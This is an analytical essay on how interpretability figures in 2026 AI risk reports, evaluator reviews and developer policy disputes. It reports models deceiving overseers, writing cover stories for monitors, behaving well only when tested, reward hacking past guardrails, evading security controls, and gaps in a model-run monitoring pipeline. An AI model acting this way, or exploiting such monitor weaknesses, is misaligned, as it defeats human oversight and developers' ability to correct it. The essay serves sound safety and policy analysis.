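Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is the most detailed public example of a company applying its own rules. It covers the period up to 15 July and focuses on two models, Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable one called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to keep Model 2 for internal use.

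In the report's main misalignment scenario, a model uses its powerful access inside an organisation to make later disasters more likely, for instance by falsifying safety research or planting weaknesses in code. Anthropic counts a computation as misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object. Understanding it fully might require "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". A model could therefore be misaligned even if everything it wrote looked harmless, so Anthropic has to argue about something it can't directly observe.

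It does so by dividing the risk into three kinds. One is misalignment that the company already knows about. The other two are unknown but severe, and either appear across a broad range of situations (pervasive misalignment) or only in narrow circumstances (context-dependent misalignment). For each kind *i*,

riskᵢ = Pᵢ × Hᵢ × Uᵢ

where P is the probability that the misalignment exists, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The total is the sum of the three. As Mowshowitz notes, this is only an accounting identity, because nobody can measure most of the terms.

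Anthropic considers unknown severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely, for four reasons:

| Evidence | What Anthropic infers | How likely it considers the misalignment on this evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Claude models | Similar training produced no such problem that anyone detected | Unlikely |
| Attempts to train misaligned models on purpose | Ordinary training probably wouldn't produce misalignment this bad, and it would be easy to see | Somewhat unlikely |
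| Review of the training these models received | It probably didn't create such a problem | Somewhat unlikely |
| Alignment assessment of these models | Testing would probably have revealed one | Unlikely |

All four depend to some extent on an earlier claim that the models lack strong covert capabilities. Anthropic bases this claim on evidence that they are bad at keeping secrets, disguising their actions, reasoning without writing it down, and misbehaving only when it is safe to do so. A model good at these things could have passed through every stage without leaving a warning. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

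Some invented numbers show how much depends on it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is severely misaligned before anyone examines it. Each of four checks would miss the problem half the time, independently of the others, and none ever raises a false alarm. If the checks find nothing, the chance falls to 1.5%. Now suppose that a misaligned model has some probability *q* of being able to hide from all four checks. The chance that it is misaligned after four clean results is

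0.2m / (0.2m + 0.8), where m = q + (1 − q) × 0.5⁴

| Chance that a misaligned model could hide from every check | Chance of misalignment after four clean results |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 11.7% |
| 100% | 20% |

A fifth behavioural check would hardly change the bottom rows. A method that could detect misalignment even in a model that controlled its outputs would help much more, and this is the best reason to want internal evidence in a report like this.

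### How much of the evidence is internal?

Evidence from inside the model supports the case but isn't central to it. None of the eight main claims in the August report's misalignment argument mentions interpretability. Mowshowitz thinks a model capable of hiding might also recognise the tests of its covert abilities, but he takes some reassurance from the natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions. Their output is useful support for the behavioural tests, though it can include false claims and miss suspicions.

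Earlier reports had a similar balance. One from Anthropic listed "Exploratory interpretability investigations" as one of seven headings supporting a claim. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April report on Mythos Preview, listed its main sources of evidence on alignment as an alignment audit, trial use within the company, checks on training, experience with earlier models and tests of covert abilities. It said that a "limited amount" of white-box investigation had provided further reassurance.

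Anthropic's everyday monitoring relies on text too. According to Mowshowitz, Claude models read samples of other Claude models' work inside the company, including their written reasoning, and pass the most worrying cases to people, who review about 50 a week. A second stage of filtering cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. Mowshowitz worries more that the discarded problems may follow a pattern that a model could learn to exploit.

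Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour as readily as it assumes in its argument. The company had run an evaluation 141,006 times with unintended internet access, including the runs that led to attacks on real systems, and found out only when events at OpenAI prompted a review. This delay is a strong objection to treating a lack of warnings as evidence of safety. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would miss pervasive misalignment, because a model that misbehaved in many kinds of situations would have given the monitors many more chances to catch it.

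Misalignment that appears only in narrow circumstances is harder to rule out. For example, a model could misbehave only when it is confident that nobody is testing it. Mowshowitz thinks this may be the more dangerous kind of misalignment. Anthropic is also less confident about this kind, though it still expects little harm.

Anthropic raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the company says its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". It therefore changed the rating because it had become less sure of its reasoning. That seems sensible, but neither term is strictly defined, so outsiders can't easily tell what would justify "medium".

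### METR's reviews

METR reviewed the misalignment argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

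Those two judgements are compatible, because someone can think a model is safe without accepting the company's proof. Redwood Research takes a similar position on the April report. Redwood challenges Anthropic's claim that the assessment would probably have caught a coherently misaligned Mythos Preview, but it doesn't consider current assessments critical because models at that level of capability seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe. This reassurance depends mostly on the models' limited abilities, so it will weaken as they improve.

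METR had much better access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the risks of automating AI research. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling in the pace of progress. Alignment assessments that "meaningfully" incorporate interpretability are due by that threshold, so if the models had crossed it, the assessments were due by July. Anthropic was already using interpretability in its audits by then, but its policy doesn't specify how much is enough, so nobody outside the company can say whether it did enough.

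METR had better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

### What embedded evaluators can see

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies with employee-like access. A model can cause serious harm inside the company before its release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, which nobody can test by talking to the finished model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem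 arose much earlier in development.

METR is the best-known example at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. It requires evaluators to have expertise in how tests go wrong and to own no shares in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and workspace, though Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings. Employee-like access could include access to activations, but many employees never read activations in their work, so the phrase alone doesn't show whether evaluators can.

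OpenAI's terms are more specific. Its assessors may receive source code, training data, monitoring records and model checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Having a checkpoint's weights would allow white-box research, but METR's arrangement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, is for *sampling* checkpoints, which means running them and collecting their output. This doesn't require activations. Only Goodfire's role explicitly involves analysing the model's internals.

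Apollo's part shows where this may become a problem. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to support:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests find no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it during use inside the company.
4. If the model reasoned about doing so, someone would detect it.

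An assessor can examine the first three largely through training records, tests and transcripts. These are less useful for the fourth if the model doesn't write down its reasoning. Apollo says that reasoning must remain legible. This is sensible, but a developer may not be able to guarantee it. If it can't, white-box methods would be the natural alternative, provided the assessor could use them and show how often they fail.

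Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if assessors have too few resources or their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

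### Should a law require interpretability?

One argument for requiring interpretability evidence is that some models recognise when they are being tested. Under a law that counts only behavioural results, regulators could approve a model for behaving well when it knew it was being watched, as Sonnet 4.5 partly did. Mowshowitz adds that this undermines tests most when the model is dangerously misaligned, since such a model has the most reason to behave differently. Regulators could demand more realistic tests and records from real use, but a model capable of hiding its intentions might defeat those too.

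*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that whether developers lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it. Yet none of the five principles it proposes for legislation is an interpretability requirement. They cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build more capable successors), and pacing (deliberately limiting how fast capabilities grow).

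There is a good reason not to require interpretability, which is that regulators would have to judge whether a company's explanation of its model was correct, and researchers have no accepted standard for that. The Federation of American Scientists memo concedes that companies' efforts are currently hard to rank. A company could submit millions of labelled features without showing that it could predict anything important about its model. The regulator might then be reassured by the paperwork, which could be worse than having no requirement.

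A fixed requirement could also make the tool it relied on less effective. Mowshowitz warns that if developers use the results of chain-of-thought monitoring in training, models will learn to obscure their reasoning. Similarly, if developers adjusted a model until a legally required probe stopped detecting deception, the model might still be deceptive in ways the probe could no longer detect.

These are strong objections to requiring explanations, but a law could require less. The memo repeats a suggestion from Amodei's 2025 essay that companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. Disclosure would reveal which companies had done nothing, though it wouldn't prove a model safe. Legislators could also require developers to keep the relevant checkpoints after a serious incident and let qualified investigators run white-box tests on them. Such a rule would have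 helped METR, which could not query the main model at OpenAI.

A more demanding rule could set a standard for results and leave the choice of method open. An outside body would plant faults in copies of a model, and the developer's auditors would have to find them by whatever means they liked. If they found 20 out of 20, the regulator could be 95% confident that they would catch at least 86% of faults like those, because

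0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

Natural faults may be harder to find. But a regulator could enforce this rule without deciding which theory of neural networks is right, and companies would have a reason to use interpretability wherever it found faults that other methods missed.

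## Are the disputes among AI developers about interpretability?

Most of the disputes are not about interpretability. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies and their critics argued about how fast to build, which models to release, who should write the rules, and whether AI should ever hold power over people. Nobody can yet reliably interpret a frontier model, which matters in nearly all of these arguments, but the two sides seldom disagree about it.

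Three questions help show whether a dispute is about interpretability: whether the parties cite it, whether they disagree about it, and whether reliable reading of models would settle the dispute. "Reliable reading" here means using a tool to predict, with a small and known error rate, how a model would behave in situations nobody had tested. No such tool exists, but imagining one shows how much people would still disagree about if they had it. No single question is enough, because people often cite things they agree on, and a dispute can depend on something nobody mentions.

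| Dispute | Do the parties cite interpretability? | Do they disagree about it? | Would reliable reading settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much to slow down | Amodei does, most others don't | Indirectly, over how long safety research will take | Much of it |
| Who should set the pace | No | No | No |
| Whether Anthropic is a safe company | Not in the main charges | Indirectly, over how hard the problem is | Partly |
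| Anthropic's leaked bill | No | No | No, though the burden of proof would matter less |
| Whether to release the strongest models | They cite hidden reasoning | Hardly | Partly |
| Models that write down less of their reasoning | They cite monitoring | Over the cause, not the importance | It would lower the stakes |
| Whether AI should hold decision-making power | No | No | No |
| Recursive self-improvement | Only in passing | Over how long to wait | Partly |

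### What Amodei wants the time for

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly. Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and this progress could outrun "our ability to understand and control these systems". The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as OpenAI's, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

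His plan has three steps: placing outside evaluators in every frontier company, establishing common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Companies would keep training models, but would take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm that they are.

Amodei saw little point in the 2023 calls for a pause because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) lists the four areas that Amodei thinks would benefit from more time: operational excellence (such as better monitoring and cleaner training environments),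 alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation.

Interpretability is one of four stated purposes, and probably not the one that Amodei's case for a short slowdown depends on most. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But on his 2025 forecasts, two extra years would end in 2029 at best, and interpretability wouldn't be a dependable diagnostic tool before 2030. Unless research speeds up a lot, most of the benefit he expects would have to come from the other three areas.

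Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, fits this reading. He lists three things that keep a model under control: training it carefully, looking inside it, and holding it back when something looks wrong. But none of his five principles for legislation is named for interpretability. They would make careful training and holding a model back legal duties, and leave looking inside it to whoever carries out the assessments.

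Ball objects instead that all four areas produce knowledge that stays inside the company. One example is a model that Anthropic deliberately trained to cheat. It tried to get round its security controls in 38% of sessions under one prompt and 86% under a more aggressive one, compared with 0% and 2% for the model it started from. Anthropic published this, but according to Ball, the security page for its coding tool still described only attacks by outsiders. Ball accepts that the experiment doesn't show that ordinary Claude models behave this way. Better interpretability would not resolve this objection, because Anthropic already had the finding and the dispute is about whom it told.

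### The replies from rivals

Elon Musk agreed with Dario Amodei's call to slow down within hours of it, and Sam Altman soon followed. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reproduces Altman's four-sentence reply. In it, Altman supports pacing and promises to admit independent evaluators, but doesn't mention interpretability. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

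The agreement dates back at least to July, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for slowing automated AI development. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic.

Agreeing to slow down doesn't mean agreeing how. In November Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, with perplexity as the shared metric, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that really comes next at position *i*, then over N tokens

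perplexity = exp(−(1/N)(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N))

A model that always gives the right token a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a 50% chance has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would presumably bar models from going below a set level until some condition is met.

Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) describes a proposal to base limits on perplexity, which measures a model's ability but not what the model will do with it. Two models could score the same even if one had a planted goal like the one in Anthropic's auditing experiment. Perplexity may also miss some gains in ability, because it measures how well a model predicts text, while much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests. The metric is attractive because rival companies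 could calculate it in the same way without agreeing on what is happening inside anyone's model.

### Who gets to decide?

Some critics object more to the plan's source than to its content. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questions whether the industry should police itself at all. Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself.

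A reliable way to read models wouldn't answer either of them. It could show that a model was dangerous, which would make Amodei's warnings harder to dismiss as a sales strategy. But a rule can be necessary and still favour the company that proposed it. A new version of Karpf's question would also arise, since somebody would have to operate the tool and decide when a reading was bad enough to stop a release.

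### The case against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the signatories accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

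These complaints are about conduct, and nobody could learn from a scan of Claude whether Anthropic should have kept its pledge. If the company could prove that each new model was safe, some signatories would probably think the race less reckless, but others would not care. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, so they are unlikely to have all had the same technical worry.

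Mowshowitz's explanation, which is closer to interpretability, is that people's opinion of Anthropic depends on how hard they think the safety problem is. Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks the problem is difficult but "within the range of what Anthropic's approaches can solve". If the problem is well beyond that range, things look grim for every company.

*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls Amodei's view the "operational excellence theory of alignment", the idea that good work and moderate caution will bring the risks down to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts the theory more than he argues for it.

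The July incidents show why the two of them could disagree about the same events. A careful engineer can close an internet connection left open by mistake without knowing anything about neural networks. Mythos 5 often kept going in replays even when it suspected that the target was real. More careful engineering could also contain a model like that, but it wouldn't explain the model's behaviour. The more of the danger comes from faults like the open connection, the better Amodei's theory looks.

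### The leaked bill and the burden of proof

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that the bill would not have required outside evaluators to have a licence, and would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Mowshowitz judged it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing, because of how much state law it would override.

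Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. By the end of November, Amodei was writing that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He added that obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from liability when it fails to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with both points. The two sides had moved closer without anyone learning anything new about how models work, which is good evidence that their dispute wasn't about interpretability.

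Poor understanding of models does make the burden of proof in such bills much more important. Suppose the best evidence puts a model's chance of causing a catastrophe between 0.1% and 10%, and nobody can narrow the range. If the government must prove that the risk is above 1%, it fails, and the company releases the model. If the company must instead prove that the risk is below 1%, it fails too, and can't release the model. If better tools narrowed the range to between 0.1% and 0.3%, the company could release the model under either rule, so lawyers for both sides would fight less over the burden of proof.

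### Models that staff don't want released

More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, that many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. One option is to keep such models for internal use. Some people want to stop training new ones altogether.

Their reasons are partly about how well people can read models. Reinforcement learning makes models better at reward hacking, which can include bypassing safety guardrails. The strongest models also show less of their reasoning. Mills's sources say some have hidden it completely or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher expects that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

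This dispute is about trust and incentives. The parties worry more openly than those in the other disputes about what they can't see, but few if any seem to think the models are easy to read. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the hardest safety work still lay ahead and said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The employees fear that executives will choose profit anyway, and several think their bosses have lost touch with how serious the risks are.

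Reliably reading a model's internals would still help a good deal. If it revealed that a model intended to deceive its developers, there would be no case for releasing that model. But a model that showed no such intention might still be too dangerous to sell, because even an honest and obedient model can help a customer attack a power grid. Developers might also find a bad goal and be unable to remove it. Mills reports that researchers have no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models, and insiders disagree about whether one can be found. So even if a scan settled whether to release a model, they could still disagree about whether to train the next one.

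### Does less readable reasoning divide the companies?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that the model writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and that Pachocki told reporters that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder. The Information reported that OpenAI had used a new technique that improved the model's performance and may have made its thoughts less transparent. OpenAI disputes this, and says it didn't reduce the written reasoning on purpose. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety nonprofit Nightingale, called the loss of insight "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face".

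So far, there is little sign that AI companies are divided over whether to sell models whose reasoning nobody can follow. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 has moved in the same direction as OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's chief scientist describes the trend as a problem. OpenAI and outside observers disagree more sharply, over the factual question of whether a choice by OpenAI caused the change.

The cause matters for policy. If a particular technique makes reasoning harder to read, companies could agree not to use it and accept somewhat weaker models. If the change comes from general progress, the same agreement would require a much larger sacrifice, because companies would have to give up some of that progress. The way to find the cause is through OpenAI's training records, which an evaluator with employee-like access could check, rather than through interpretability. Interpretability could make the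 question less urgent, since people would worry less about reasoning that a model doesn't write down if they could read it another way.

### Should AI ever be in charge?

Some Anthropic employees believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. Mills (2026) describes rivals' reactions in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work. Altman wants people to keep "agency over the future". Musk expects superintelligence to leave humans "like pet Labradors", which is more a forecast than a recommendation.

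Amodei's position is less clear than his critics suggest. In February he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. He has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he calls it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering free will, and distinguishes an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car.

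Nobody in this exchange bases their argument on interpretability. People who favour handing over some decisions point to self-driving cars and say it makes sense for humans to drive much less once statistics show fewer crashes. This evidence is purely behavioural, and it would be just as good if nobody understood the car's network. On the other side, Wang's objection would still hold even if the AI were proved to be kind and wise.

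One weakness of the comparison with cars is that a car company can count crashes over millions of similar journeys, while a government that let an AI distribute a country's resources would have no such record. A badly motivated AI might also behave perfectly until it had that power. Reading the model would matter here because justifying trust in it would require some evidence about its motives. Such evidence could show whether the AI deserved trust, but Wang and Altman are mostly arguing that people should keep control whether it does or not.

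### How long to wait before AI improves AI

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI to write code for filtering data. At the other, models would build their successors "without any human intervention and understanding", which he considers too dangerous for any company to attempt. Presumably he means that people should be able to follow the research and stop it. He can't mean that they must understand how the model computes, since no frontier model would meet that standard today.

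He proposes a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, of what these waits would achieve:

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
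|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians from very wide distributions, and the longer wait would have to start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. The delays are short partly because a developer can keep using its previous model during the wait. The group also estimates that delaying one large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it suspects this estimate is slightly too low.

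If the estimates are about right, Amodei's speed limit would not provide the year or two he asked for in September, since two months is only a sixth of a year. Even a 90-day wait is shorter than Apollo's four-month visit to OpenAI, or the time Anthropic's interpretability team allows for its medium-term research. Evaluators could run existing tools on a new model in that time, but would hardly have time to invent better ones. Amodei also proposes other measures, including a government power to block training, so the wait would not have to provide the whole delay.

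Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants AI development to stop. He compares the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei was offering to slow to about 50 km/h, but after reading about the 14-day wait he changed this to 85. Even if AI needed six more generations of Claude to reach a decisive level, as Häggström assumes for the sake of argument, six such waits would total only 84 days.

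### A year or two, or many years

The best argument that interpretability is a hidden cause of these disputes comes from the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a great difference. Lifland writes that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and that even with AI helping on the research, nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI.

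Much policy follows from that estimate. If safety researchers need less time than the United States' lead over China, American companies can slow down by themselves and still finish first. If researchers need much more time than that, the only safe course is an agreement with China. Lifland thinks the American lead is far too short. He therefore wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and the government to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume research only if that failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei includes talks with China in his plan, but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

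Part of the gap between Amodei and Lifland may come from their different targets. Suppose the risk of disaster starts at 20% and each year of extra safety work halves it. After two years it would be 5%, which counts as "greatly reduced". Getting it below 0.1% would take eight years, which counts as "many". Someone could therefore accept both claims. But in November Amodei also wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". To get from 20% to 0.1% in two years, researchers would have to cut the risk about fourteenfold each year. If he believes something like this is possible, he and Lifland do disagree about how fast safety research can go.

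Even then, interpretability is only part of what they disagree about. Lifland writes about knowing how to *align* an AI, which also requires training methods that work. Researchers might find a reliable training method without understanding the network it produces, or understand a network well enough to see that it is dangerous but not know how to fix it. Neither Amodei nor Lifland gives separate estimates for interpretability and the other parts of alignment, so it is unclear how much of the gap interpretability accounts for.

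Interpretability matters more directly to Amodei's and Lifland's choice of rule, and this is probably the closest it comes to dividing two proposals. Amodei sees promise in blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Lifland prefers caps on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. An inspector can check computing power by counting chips and hours, but would have to judge how safe a model is to apply Amodei's rule. Lifland expects such judgements to be contested, given the state of the science. If researchers could read models reliably, Amodei's rule would be workable and a cap would look needlessly crude, because it would slow safe and dangerous research equally.

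### A premise they share

Häggström compares developing AI to driving in fog. He and Amodei both accept that developers don't understand their models well. Both would feel safer moving faster if that understanding improved, and would want to slow down if it got worse. They disagree about how much danger it is reasonable to accept until it improves, and about whether developers can stop without letting worse ones overtake them.

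In most of their disputes, AI developers agree that models are poorly understood and disagree about how to respond. Interpretability is not the subject of these disputes, but it matters to the positions of Amodei, Pachocki and the employees who spoke to Mills, because all of them would give different advice if anyone could read a model reliably.

Developers who share a premise can come to dispute it if the evidence changes. Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that if Anthropic ever came to believe differently, "we would stop". Strong evidence that nobody could ever detect a hidden goal in a very capable model might bring him much closer to Häggström's position. It might also split the developers, since a company that trusted behavioural tests could reasonably carry on. So far the open disagreements about interpretability, such as the one between Cammarata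 and Hilton, have been among researchers and have had little to do with whether their employers want to slow down.

### The view that institutions come first

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of human and organisational change will shape AI's effects more than capability will. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. They want to reform institutions, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

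In VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*, Kapoor describes interpretability as valuable but "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour, and as one tool among many. That it isn't sufficient is hard to dispute, because a company can understand exactly why its model is dangerous and release it anyway, which is what Mills's sources fear.

Interpretability isn't necessary for a model to behave safely, just as people didn't need to know how aspirin worked to use it for decades. But it may be necessary for knowing in advance that a model will behave safely. A model that can recognise tests may behave well only during them, which a drug can't do, so its good record is weaker evidence than a drug trial.

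Resilience avoids part of this problem. A hospital that can run without its computers for a week is better protected from the botnet Amodei fears, whether or not anyone can interpret the agents behind it. But hospitals and governments also need years to change, and Amodei's estimate for the botnet was 6 to 12 months.
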